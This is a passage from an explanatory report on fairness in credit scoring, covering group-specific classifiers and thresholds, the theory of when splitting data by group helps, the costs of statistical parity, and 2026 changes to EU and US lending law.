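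The exception is meant to be available before the main requirements for high-risk systems, so that developers can prepare. Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* gives the exception's starting date as 2 February 2025, long before the amendment was adopted. The main requirements will apply to lending and recruitment systems from 2 December 2027.

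Article 4a does not mention using an applicant's ethnic origin to make a decision about that applicant. For providers of high-risk systems, it refers to duties in Article 10 about the data used to train, validate and test a model. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act defines training data separately from input data, which a working system uses to produce its output. The deletion condition also suggests that Article 4a does not cover using ethnic origin in individual decisions. A lender with a different threshold for each ethnic group would need every new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as it used those thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with deleting the data once the bias has been corrected.

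A lender could argue that separate thresholds are a way to correct bias, and that Article 4a now covers deployers, who work with live decisions. The article's wording does not rule this out. But deployers can also use data on group membership to monitor the results of those decisions, and the lender would still have to show that using it for each decision was strictly necessary when blind methods exist.

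Even if the lender won that argument, it would only have an exception from data protection law. Article 4a doesn't authorize anyone to treat applicants differently because of their ethnic origin, so the lender would need a separate justification under discrimination law. It would also need one to use thresholds that differ by sex, even though sex is not a special category of data and the lender doesn't need Article 4a to record it or to compare approval rates for men and women.

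## What separate classifiers need from the data

A lender that is legally allowed to record and use group membership can still lack the data to train a good classifier for each group. It needs enough past cases from every group, and outcomes that mean the same thing in every group. Collecting more records solves a shortage of cases but doesn't correct outcomes that were recorded wrongly.

### Borrowing data from other groups

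Splitting the data by group leaves few cases for small groups, and a classifier trained on few cases may learn patterns that appear in the sample only by chance. Dwork and colleagues address this with transfer learning, which uses data from one population to learn about another. When the lender trains a classifier for one group, it counts each case from outside the group as a fraction θ of a case from inside it. At θ = 1 the lender pools all its data, and at θ = 0 it uses only the group's own.

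The best θ depends on how well other groups' data show which classifiers work in this one. Write ℓ for a classifier's error rate in a group. The number Δ is a limit that must hold for any two groups *j* and *k* and any two classifiers *c* and *c′*:

$$\left|\big(\ell_j(c)-\ell_j(c')\big)-\big(\ell_k(c)-\ell_k(c')\big)\right| \le \Delta$$

If Δ is 0.02 and *c* beats *c′* by five percentage points in one group, *c* must beat *c′* by three to seven points in the other. One group may be much harder to predict than the other, as long as the performance gap between any two classifiers is roughly the same in both. With the reversed feature, the rule that is perfect for one group is wrong about everyone in the other, and Δ reaches its maximum of 2.

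The lender should ignore outside data once the group's own cases, $n_k$, satisfy

$$n_k \ge \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\,\log\frac{2|C|}{\delta}$$

Here |*C*| is the number of classifiers in the family, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and the logarithm is natural. With Δ = 0.1, a million classifiers and δ = 0.05, the lender needs about 3,500 cases. If Δ is 0.05, it needs about 14,000, because outside data are then a better guide and stay useful for longer. At Δ = 0.1, making the family a thousand times larger adds about 1,400 cases.

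Suppose a group has 1,000 cases, there are 9,000 from other groups, and the other values are the same. For a given number of approvals, the theory then guarantees with 95% probability that the trained classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible one by no more than this:

| Weight on each outside case | Largest excess error |
|---|---|
| 0 (own data only) | 18.7 points |
| 0.29 (the best weight) | 14.1 points |
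| 1 (all data pooled) | 14.9 points |

These are worst-case guarantees, and real classifiers usually do better. But even a group with 3,500 cases has a guarantee of only ten points, so a lender can use the rule to decide when to stop borrowing data, but not to judge whether its classifier is good. A lender also rarely knows Δ, and without it would have to choose the weight by testing, as in the 2018 experiments.

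### When splitting helps

Wang and colleagues measure what separate classifiers can add with a quantity they call the benefit of splitting. If $L_s(h)$ is the loss of classifier *h* in group *s*, then

$$\text{benefit of splitting} = \min_h \max_s L_s(h) \;-\; \max_s \min_h L_s(h)$$

The benefit of separate classifiers is the loss in the worse-served group under the best group-blind classifier, minus the loss in the worse-served group when each group has its own best classifier. With unlimited data, this benefit can't be negative.

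The benefit of separate classifiers depends on how similar the groups' features are and how differently those features relate to the outcome. If the relationship is the same in both groups, one rule works for both and splitting adds nothing. Splitting also adds nothing if the groups' features never overlap, because a flexible group-blind rule can then use them to tell the groups apart. The benefit is greatest when the groups have similar features but the same features predict different outcomes in each group, as in the reversed-feature example.

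A lender that looks only at overall accuracy may miss a large benefit to a small group. Wang and colleagues show that the overall gain from separate classifiers cannot exceed the smaller group's share of the population multiplied by the average difference between the two groups' chances of success given the same inputs. If the group makes up 5% of applicants, separate classifiers can raise overall accuracy by at most five percentage points, even if every prediction about the group goes from wrong to right.

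With limited data, splitting can do harm. Wang and colleagues' result for finite samples sets an upper and a lower limit on the benefit. The upper limit is the rate at which the two trained classifiers disagree, plus an allowance for sampling error. The lower limit is half that rate, minus the distance between the groups' features, three times the average training error and the same allowance, which is

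$$\Omega = 4\,\max_s \sqrt{\frac{2D\log(6n_s)+2\log(8/\delta)}{n_s}}$$

*D* measures how flexible the family of classifiers is, and equals 11 for linear classifiers with ten inputs. Ω depends on the size of the smaller group. If that group has 10,000 cases and δ is 0.05, Ω is about 0.64, which is too large to be informative when error rates run from 0 to 1. With a million cases it is still about 0.08. The theorem shows which factors matter, but a lender has to test on held-out cases to find out whether splitting will help.

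The experiment with 40 datasets fits the theory. Where groups differed in both their features and their best classifiers, separate training clearly improved logistic regression, a standard linear method, on every dataset. It brought little benefit on some of these datasets with decision trees seven levels deep, which are more flexible. Because every group was large, the experiment doesn't show what happens to a group with 200 cases.

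### Checking that each group gains

*Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) proposes two conditions for each group's classifier. It must be at least as accurate for that group as a pooled classifier that ignores membership (rationality) and as any other group's classifier (envy-freeness). When both conditions hold, and if people want accurate predictions, most members of each group have no reason to hide or misreport their membership.

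Classifiers can meet both conditions on the training data and fail them on new cases. Ustun and colleagues prove that they will probably hold for new cases if every group *z* has

$$n_z \ge \frac{64\ln|H| + 4\ln(2|Z|^2/\delta)}{\hat\varepsilon_z^{\,2}}$$

where |*H*| is the number of classifiers in the family, |*Z*| the number of groups, and $\hat\varepsilon_z$ the smallest advantage that the group's own classifier showed in training. With two groups, a million classifiers, δ = 0.05 and an advantage of ten points, each group needs about 90,000 cases. That is roughly 26 times the 3,500 at which the lender should stop borrowing data.

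Few small groups could meet that requirement, so Ustun and colleagues also offer a practical test. Their procedure starts from a pooled classifier and splits the data by one attribute at a time. It then discards any set of classifiers in which a group's assigned classifier does significantly worse on that group's held-out cases than the pooled classifier or another group's classifier. When they paired the procedure with a method that directly minimizes mistakes, no group did detectably worse in either comparison on five datasets about income, rearrest, sleep apnea and lung cancer. The procedure used only two classifiers for the six groups in the sleep apnea data. Training a separate logistic regression for every group failed at least one comparison on three of the five datasets.

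The test treats separate classifiers as harmless until the data show otherwise, which Ustun and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. The test could easily miss harm to a group with few held-out cases.

Both conditions also assume that people want accuracy. A patient usually does, but a loan applicant who will default would prefer a classifier that mistakenly approves her. Ustun and colleagues mainly have medicine in mind, and they consider parity appropriate for hiring and sentencing.

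Adding group membership to a shared classifier can also harm some groups. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, trained a logistic regression with and without age and sex to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnea.

| Group | People | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
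| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

These errors were measured on the training data, but the same pattern appeared in the test data. The model makes one adjustment for sex and another for age, but a combination of the two may need a different adjustment. In an invented example, all 25 young men and all 25 old women have a disease, while the 24 young women and 27 old men do not. A model without age and sex predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 mistakes. The best linear model with age and sex makes 24 mistakes, but it misclassifies all the young women, whom the simpler model classified correctly.

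Suriyakumar and colleagues tested standard models of this kind on six clinical datasets. On four of them, at least one group would have had significantly fewer errors with the simpler model or with predictions meant for another group. Training a separate model for each group did not reliably fix this problem. It removed every significant case on a dataset about heart patients, but on the sleep apnea data it raised the test error by 7.8 points for one group while cutting the overall error by 7 points. They conclude that the most reliable safeguard is to check each group's results.

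A lender with no record of group membership can't split its data by group, but it can look for groups in the other features. In *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025) jointly train a model that assigns people to groups and a separate classifier for each group. They do this so that each learned group does better with its own classifier than with the pooled one or another group's.

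In their comparisons, splitting by a recorded attribute (race, sex or age) gave lower accuracy than a pooled classifier on four of five datasets. On three of those four, the loss was similar to or smaller than the variation between random splits of the data. The clear loss was on German credit data, where splitting by sex reduced accuracy from 70.7% to 65.9%. That dataset has only 1,000 records, so a shortage of cases is a plausible explanation.

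Cai and colleagues' own method reached 74.2% on the German data. Some of the gain may come from greater flexibility, because the method uses a neural network to assign people to groups while the pooled classifier is a plain logistic regression. The learned groups also may not match the groups that discrimination law protects, so a guarantee for each learned group does not ensure the same for women or a racial minority. The lender still can't check for parity between the protected groups.

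### When the records are wrong about one group

Suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers from each of two groups, and 60 in each group repaid. In each group, 15 of those who repaid used one particular branch, the same for both groups. Staff there recorded group 2's repaid loans as defaults, so that group's recorded repayment rate is 45%. For simplicity, suppose the lender's other data predict repayment perfectly.

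A separate classifier for group 2 learns to reject people who use that branch. Its decisions all match the records, because the repayers whom the staff misreported can be identified exactly from the lender's data, but it turns away 15 people who would repay. The four-fifths rule would flag the system because the selection-rate ratio is 45/60, or 0.75.

Parity would raise group 2's selection rate to the correct 60%, but whether the extra loans go to people who would repay them depends on the score. These results are for group 2. In group 1, every rule approves only the 60 repayers.

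| Rule | Approved in group 2 | Errors according to the records | True errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 45 | 0 | 15 |
| Separate classifiers with parity | 60 | 15 | About 22 |
| Pooled score with parity | 60 | 15 | 0 |

With a separate classifier, all 55 people recorded as defaulters look the same, so the lender has to choose the extra 15 at random. On average, only four of them are repayers. The lender then approves 11 defaulters and still rejects 11 repayers, making 22 errors compared with 15 without parity. A pooled score works better because it also uses group 1's accurate records. It gives repayers from the branch a 50% chance of repaying and the real defaulters no chance, so the lender can pick the right 60 people in each group.

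Here, the pooled model gains from assuming that the branch means the same thing in both groups, the same assumption that made it fail on the reversed feature. The lender can't tell from the records alone which situation it is in. Measured on those records, the benefit of splitting is 7.5 points, and group 2's own classifier easily passes the rationality test. More records of the same kind would only make the lender more confident in the wrong rule.

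If the staff instead misreported a random quarter of group 2's repayers, the lender could not tell from its data which ones. Every repayer in group 2 would then have a recorded 75% chance of repaying, compared with 100% in group 1. A lender that approves anyone above 50% would still make the right decisions, but one that needs a six-in-seven chance to break even would reject all of group 2. The ranking within group 2 would still be correct, so statistical parity with a 60% approval rate in each group would fully correct the decisions, even with separate classifiers.

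### Missing outcomes and noisier scores

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. A group with 10,000 past applicants and an approval rate of 20% therefore supplies 2,000 outcomes, fewer than the 3,500 in the earlier calculation.

The missing outcomes can also bias a separate classifier's estimates. Suppose 100 people in each group have the same score, and 60 in each would repay. Loan officers approve everyone in group 1 but only the 40 people in group 2 who impress them most at an interview, and 32 of those 40 repay. The recorded repayment rates are then 60% in group 1 and 80% in group 2, so a separate classifier without data from the interviews will overestimate repayment in group 2. If the officers had chosen badly and only 16 of the 40 had repaid, it would underestimate repayment. If they had approved nobody in group 2 at that score, it would have no cases at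 that score to learn from, whereas a pooled classifier could use group 1's.

Even when the outcomes are correct and complete, the lender may have less useful information about one group. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, models a lender whose score is its best estimate of a person's ability to repay. If a person's true ability is *a* and the average in the group is μ, the expected score is

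$$(1-\gamma)\,\mu + \gamma a$$

where γ is the share of the variation in ability that the score captures. Poor information lowers γ and pulls scores towards the group's average. Suppose the average is 50 in both groups and two applicants each have an ability of 90. If γ is 0.8 in one group and 0.5 in the other, their expected scores are 82 and 70, so a threshold of 75 would probably exclude the applicant whose group the lender knows less about. A low threshold has the opposite effect, because poor information also raises the scores of people with low ability.

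Groups with different averages can get different results even when the scores are equally informative. Reich used a US Census survey to predict, from only assets, debt and income, who would pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. About 93% of people who had studied beyond high school paid, compared with 89% of those who had not. Although the model did not use education, at every threshold people who went on to pay were less likely to pass if they were in the less educated group.

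Reich's preferred remedy is "affirmative information", or collecting more data about the group with the lower average. In a simulation, the lender used many more survey answers to score less educated applicants. It approved more of the applicants in both groups who would repay than it did by lowering the threshold for less educated applicants, except when defaults cost the lender little. However, extra data cost money, and when the threshold is low, they can push some good applicants' scores below it.

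Training a separate classifier for a group does not supply information missing from the data. In the earlier example, both groups had a 50% base rate, but one was split between people with scores of 90% and 10%, while everyone in the other had a score of 50%. People in both groups might vary equally in how likely they are to repay, with the lender unable to tell them apart in the second group. If the lender approved half of each group to achieve parity, it would choose the people with 90% scores from the first group and a random half of the second. The repayment rates among approved borrowers would then be 90% and 50%.

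### How much parity should correct

Parity corrects biased records by the right amount only if the groups' true base rates are equal. Both rates were 60% in the example of the misreported loans. Suppose instead that group 2's true rate is lower and the staff still record a quarter of its repaid loans as defaults. The next table compares group 2's true base rate with the selection rates the lender would reach by following the records or by imposing parity at 60%.

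| True base rate in group 2 | Recorded base rate | Following the records | Parity at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 15 points too low | Correct |
| 52% | 39% | 13 points too low | 8 points too high |
| 48% | 36% | 12 points too low | 12 points too high |
| 40% | 30% | 10 points too low | 20 points too high |

Parity is closer to the truth when group 2's real base rate is between 48% and 60%, and further from it when that rate is below 48%. Someone who defends parity as a correction for biased labels therefore needs evidence about the true rates, or a reason to believe they are close.

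A recorded repayment rate of 45% for group 2 could mean that 60% of the loans were repaid and staff recorded a quarter of those as defaults, or that 45% were repaid and the records are accurate. The lender could find out by tracing a sample of the group's recorded defaults. If 27% of them were actually repaid, the true base rate is about 60%, and if none were, it is 45%. The lender could then correct the records it has checked and retrain, or use the decoupling procedure with the number of approvals for each group preset from the corrected rates.

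## Lending

Credit bureaus record whether millions of people pay their debts, so researchers can estimate what each fairness rule would cost a lender. The records cover only people who already have credit, because nobody observes repayment on a loan that every lender refused.

### Profit under five rules

Hardt and colleagues compared lending rules using a sample of 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, and parity earned the least. The scores run from 300 to 850, and the groups were Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. Default meant falling at least 90 days behind on any account within 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for prime-rate loans, which corresponds to 82% of people not defaulting. The researchers therefore assumed a lender that breaks even at 82%, so that one default wipes out the earnings from about 4.6 good loans.

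| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each group, chosen for profit | 100% |
| One threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal shares of non-defaulters approved | 92.8% |
| Equal shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters approved | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

A lender that cared only about profit and could use race would set each group's threshold at the score where 82% of that group's members do not default. Using one threshold for everyone would reduce that profit by only 0.7%, so separate thresholds would be worth little to such a lender. Separate classifiers might be worth more, but nobody could test this with data that contained only finished scores.

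Statistical parity reduced the lender's profit by about 30% compared with a single threshold, more than four times the reduction from approving the same share of non-defaulters in each group. Black people who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than other non-defaulters under a single threshold, but easier under parity.

Requiring a lender to approve the same share of defaulters in every group, as well as the same share of people who repay, is expensive because the scores were most accurate for white people and less accurate for the other groups, including Asian people. The lender cannot benefit from its better information about white applicants and has to classify every group as poorly as the one it predicts worst.

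If the lender only has to approve the same share of non-defaulters in each group, it can still use that information. It also loses money when it predicts badly, because it must accept more defaulters from a group whose defaults it predicts poorly to reach enough of the good borrowers. Hardt and colleagues see this as an incentive to collect better data. With a single threshold for all groups, applicants bear more of the harm from bad predictions, and a lender may not find it worthwhile to study a small group.

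The outcome in this study was default on any account, which is much more common than default on a new loan. At a score of 620 the chances are about 18% and 2%. If *d* is the chance of default on any account, the assumed profit from a loan is proportional to

$$1 - \frac{d}{0.18}$$

Suppose the chance of default on a new loan is always one-ninth of *d*, and the lender breaks even at 2%. The formula is then the same, so parity would still cost about 30%. But almost everyone would count as a non-defaulter, so approving the same share of non-defaulters in each group would be nearly the same as approving the same share of each group, and the cheaper rule would lose most of its advantage over parity. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader outcome because it shows the differences between their fairness rules more clearly.

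### Separate thresholds for lower-income areas

In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) tested thresholds that depend on where an applicant lives. They compared lower-income census tracts with all other tracts. A tract counts as lower-income if its median income is below 80% of the median for its metropolitan area, or for its state if it is outside a metropolitan area.

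The researchers used a sample of credit records from 2000 to 2021. They trained two models, a logistic regression and XGBoost, to predict whether people who were not in default would stay out of it for the next two years. XGBoost builds decision trees in sequence, with each tree focused on the cases that earlier trees predicted badly. Neither model used location. The researchers trained each model on two years of data and tested it on a later period, then repeated this across the sample.

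XGBoost predicted better than logistic regression, but both models were less accurate in lower-income areas. With a single threshold for XGBoost scores, a person who would repay had a 91% chance of approval outside those areas and an 85% chance inside them. Meursault and colleagues removed the gap by lowering the threshold in lower-income areas until people there who would repay also had about a 91% chance of approval. They kept the original threshold for other areas, so nobody in those other areas lost a loan.

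Lowering the threshold also meant lending to more people who would default. The researchers scored the lender's results as the number of repaid loans minus four times the number of defaults. Closing the gap lowered this score by about 0.6%.

A lender could recover the lost profit by adopting a better model at the same time. Moving from logistic regression with a single threshold to XGBoost with separate thresholds cut the gap from 7 percentage points to zero and raised the profit measure from just under 990 to just under 995, out of a maximum of 1,000. The gain in profit came from the better model, so a lender that would have adopted XGBoost anyway still gives up about 0.6% by using separate thresholds.

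The study's figures for borrowers are harder to accept. With a single threshold, 58.6% of people in lower-income areas would get a loan and repay it, and 2.3% would get one and default. With separate thresholds, those shares would be 68.2% and 4.1%. But closing a gap of six or seven points among repayers cannot add 9.6 points to the share of the whole population that gets and repays a loan. By the study's measure, 9.6 more repaid loans and 1.8 more defaults per 100 people would also be a gain (9.6 − 4 × 1.8 = 2.4), although the paper reports a loss. A lower threshold does add both repayers and defaulters, but these figures don't reliably show how many.

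The study supports group-specific thresholds more than it supports parity or separate classifiers. The thresholds gave repayers in each group the same chance of approval but let overall approval rates differ, and the same model scored everyone. The results come from a hypothetical lender with data pooled from many real ones, so a particular bank might find a different cost.

### What a default costs the borrower

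The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*, a plain-language account of the study, points out that defaults also harm borrowers. A default can lead to debt collection and court action, and it can significantly lower a person's credit score, making later loans harder to get.

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled how loans affect borrowers' credit scores. Their simulation, based on the 2003 credit scores, assumed that repaying a loan raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan therefore raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds, as in the earlier model of people who apply again. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs a repayment chance of 80% to break even. Loans to people whose chance of repayment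 is between two-thirds and 80% lose the lender money on average but raise the borrowers' expected scores.

Liu and colleagues proved that statistical parity, or a rule that approves the same share of repayers in each group, can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on how far down the group's ranking the lender must go to meet the rule. In their model, a lender that seeks only profit does not lower the group's average score, provided the chance of repayment it requires is high enough that borrowers' scores rise on average.

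Their model projects one step ahead and uses assumed score changes. An average can also hide substantial harm. If 75% of the additional borrowers repay, their average score rises by about 19 points, but the 25% who don't repay lose 150 points each. Meursault and colleagues count those borrowers as worse off than if the lender had refused them.

### Protected characteristics in US credit scoring

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally prohibited discrimination by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implements the Act through Regulation B, which it amended in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

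The official commentary to Regulation B allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age to predict repayment, as long as it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. The commentary prohibits using any other protected characteristic as a variable. A lender therefore cannot add race or sex to a shared scoring model, and training a separate model for each race or sex would use the prohibited characteristic even more directly.

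The exception for age allows lenders to use separate scorecards as well as to include age as an input. An older part of the commentary, which the 2026 rule did not amend, describes lenders that score applicants under 30 on one scorecard and everyone else on another. Each scorecard uses the information that best predicts repayment for its age group. This is a legal form of decoupling, but it aims at accuracy within each group, and lenders do not have to equalize approval rates between the two.

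Living in a lower-income area is not a protected characteristic under the Act, so the thresholds in the Philadelphia study are not automatically illegal. But neighbourhood often correlates with race, so lenders typically leave location out of their decisions. Meursault and colleagues do not decide whether lenders could legally use such thresholds.

### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

For almost fifty years, Regulation B treated disparate impact as a possible violation of the Act. A lender could defend a practice as meeting a legitimate business need, but could still lose if another practice would have met that need about as well with a smaller disparity.

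In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB proposed its amendments to Regulation B that November, received about 64,500 comments, and adopted the amendments unchanged in April 2026. The regulation now provides that the "effects test", its name for disparate impact, does not apply under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule.

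The CFPB argues that the Act lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court relied on when it allowed disparate-impact claims under other laws. Opponents reply that Congress had those employment cases in mind when it expanded the Act in 1976, and that committee reports from the time confirm this. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows these claims. Commenters told the CFPB that one federal appeals court had held that it does, and that two others had assumed so without deciding.

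Courts do not have to accept the CFPB's reading, so a borrower can still sue under the Act and ask a judge to reject that reading. Two lawsuits also seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed one in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the other in Massachusetts on 29 October. It is a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs in that case. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* also reports the second case.

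Federal enforcement changed before the regulation did. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact to supervise lenders or enforce the law. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing such claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

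Mortgage lenders still face claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court read in 2015 as covering disparate impact. The federal housing department has proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation, but repeal would not reverse the Court's decision. State laws may cover disparate impact in other kinds of credit, such as car loans and credit cards.

Lenders therefore now face less federal pressure to avoid unequal approval rates, but setting separate thresholds by race or sex is still disparate treatment. The rule may also affect lenders that pursue parity without using group membership, because it still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies if a lender designs or applies them with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic.

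In the earlier example with 900 loans, the lender used an applicant's district only because it helped identify members of group B and approve more of them. If A and B were racial groups, that use would closely fit the prohibition. A lower threshold for poorer areas is easier to defend if the lender's purpose is to serve people of every race there. The CFPB's text does not settle how much evidence of intent a court would need.

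### Special purpose credit programmes

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also makes an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which lend to people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. These programmes may limit eligibility by a characteristic that lenders normally cannot consider. Meursault and colleagues suggest that they could be a starting point for making group-specific thresholds legal.

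Before July 2026, a bank could limit a programme to one racial group if its usual standards would probably have led it to refuse members of that group or offer them worse terms. The bank needed a written plan and evidence of need, but not the CFPB's approval. In effect, it could lower its requirements for that group. Fannie Mae, the large US mortgage finance company, planned programmes for people in majority-Black areas that lenders had historically avoided or underserved.

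The new rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They may still use other protected characteristics, such as religion, marital status and age, under stricter conditions. The plan must explain why the programme could not meet its aims without using the characteristic. For every borrower, the lender must also have evidence that, without the programme, the characteristic would prevent the person from receiving the credit.

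Under the last condition, a bank that wanted to run a programme for members of a religion, for example, would need evidence that, without the programme, their religion would prevent them from getting the loan. If the bank's own standards excluded them, this evidence would come close to an admission of illegal discrimination. NCLC argues that the new conditions make for-profit programmes practically impossible.

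These restrictions do not apply to programmes run by non-profit organizations or authorized by federal or state law. But federal agencies have also withdrawn their encouragement. In June 2026, the CFPB rescinded its guidance on how to design a programme (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers*, 2026). In August, seven agencies rescinded a 2022 statement encouraging lenders to offer such programmes (Volkova, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*, 2026). Some banks had already ended theirs (Place, *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban*, 2026).

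### A Finnish scorecard

In March 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal decided a case about a credit company that openly used group membership in its scoring. The company had refused to finance a man's online purchase after scoring him on his sex, first language, age and place of residence. It gave women more points than men and Swedish speakers more points than Finnish speakers. The man would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

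The company had relied on group statistics and not assessed the man's own ability to pay. The tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds. It prohibited the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000.

The Finnish scorecard was a coupled classifier. It lowered every man's score by the same amount for being male, however reliable he was. A separate model for men, trained on income and payment history, could have distinguished reliable men from unreliable ones. But it would still have applied a different rule to the applicant because of his sex, so it would probably still have been direct discrimination, even with better predictions.

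### How lenders test their models

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes what US lenders do, based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors conducted before the CFPB finalized its rule. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair lending law described a dedicated team that monitored compliance, although the tests varied a good deal.

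Many institutions begin by rating each model's risk, and look most closely at models that approve or price loans. Staff then remove protected characteristics and close proxies from the model's inputs, and ask whether each remaining input has a sensible connection to creditworthiness. Some keep lists of inputs that modellers may use, may not use, or must discuss with the fair lending team.

Statistics cannot replace this review. Hardt and colleagues compare two scores, one that uses information such as the languages spoken at a person's home and one that uses wealth. In their example, home language helps predict repayment only because it indicates a person's group, while wealth affects repayment directly and happens to differ between groups. They construct the two cases so that the score, outcome and group membership are statistically related in exactly the same way. A test that uses only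 those three variables cannot tell the cases apart, so somebody has to know what the input means.

Lenders also have difficulty finding out which group each applicant belongs to. Lenders generally cannot ask about race outside mortgage lending, except in limited circumstances such as testing their own compliance. Many estimate it from surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Black and colleagues found that the method had become an industry standard, largely because the CFPB had published a paper on it.

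Mistakes in these estimates can hide a disparity. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B, a ratio of 0.75. If the groups are equally large and the method assigns one person in five to the wrong group at random, the lender will measure approval rates of 57% and 48%, a ratio of 0.84, which would pass the four-fifths rule. Real mistakes are not random, since a method that uses addresses is more likely to misclassify people who live among members of another group. If those people are also more likely to get loans, the measured disparity can be too large instead.

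Lenders use selection-rate ratios, which they call adverse impact ratios, and other measures such as the difference between groups' average scores relative to the spread of scores. They choose their own limits because regulators have not set a standard. Testing mostly covers race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics.

One institution compared each model's predicted default rates with the groups' past default rates. If the model did not widen the existing differences, staff considered its fair lending risk low. This amounts to accepting unequal base rates as a reason for unequal approvals, which a lender committed to parity would not do. It also assumes that past default rates are a sound standard, although earlier lending practices may have affected who received loans and on what terms.

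### Searching for a less discriminatory model

When a model fails the test, many lenders look for a less discriminatory algorithm, meaning one that predicts about as well with a smaller disparity. Most people Black and colleagues interviewed relied mainly on drop-one analysis, in which staff remove one input, retrain the model, check the results, and repeat for each input.

Drop-one analysis, which removes one input at a time, can miss the cause of a disparity when several inputs carry the same information. If a postcode and a choice of shop both reveal an applicant's group, the model can use either one after staff remove the other, so only removing both would change the disparity. A model with 100 inputs has 4,950 possible pairs, so testing every pair takes far more work than testing each input alone.

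A few lenders train thousands of models with different designs and choose the one with the smallest disparity among those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best. This resembles the final step of decoupling, but each candidate is a single model for everybody, so a search among simple models could not solve problems such as a feature that predicts opposite outcomes in different groups.

Some lenders would not accept even a tiny loss of performance. One interviewee described modellers who objected to a change of one millionth in the AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks good risks above bad ones. Another said firms may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, and asked why they could not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. The business side usually makes the final choice, and may keep the original model and accept the legal risk.

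Many firms also prevent modellers from seeing applicants' race or sex, or even the results of bias tests. The compliance team may tell them to change a model without explaining what is wrong with it. One firm gives modellers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can use it, because repeated tests could let them infer the demographic information.

The CFPB is concerned that disparate-impact liability encourages lenders to consider protected characteristics when they design their policies. The interviews support part of that concern, because lenders used estimated race to test and sometimes replace their models. But many of the same lenders avoided using it to train those models, and rejected newer methods of reducing disparities because they feared claims of disparate treatment. Training a separate classifier for each race would go much further than most of them considered safe.

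The interviewees said regulators' inspections influenced their work more than lawsuits did. One lawyer said their institution would not do its review without the legal risk. Now that the CFPB has stopped looking for disparate impact, some lenders may well test less, although mortgage lenders and lenders in states with strong laws still have reasons to continue.

### Which conditions hold in lending

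Base rates differ between groups in the credit data, which makes parity costly. Parity reduced simulated profit by about 30% compared with a single threshold. The figure depends on old records and an assumed cost of default, but a lender that had to approve equal shares of every racial group would probably lose a noticeable amount of profit.

The example of an organization that deliberately picks unqualified people fits lending less well, because a lender loses money when borrowers default. Careless selection is more plausible, particularly when a credit score predicts poorly for a group. US credit law does not require parity. Lenders have mostly used selection-rate ratios to decide which models need further review, and they can do that even if parity is not a complete definition of fairness.

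The evidence that separate classifiers would do much better is weak. Separate thresholds added only 0.7% to profit in the 2003 data. Scores predict less well for some groups, but possibly because their credit files contain less useful information, which separate training cannot supply. Neither the study of credit scores by race nor the Philadelphia study tested separately trained models, and neither found an input that predicts opposite outcomes in different groups.

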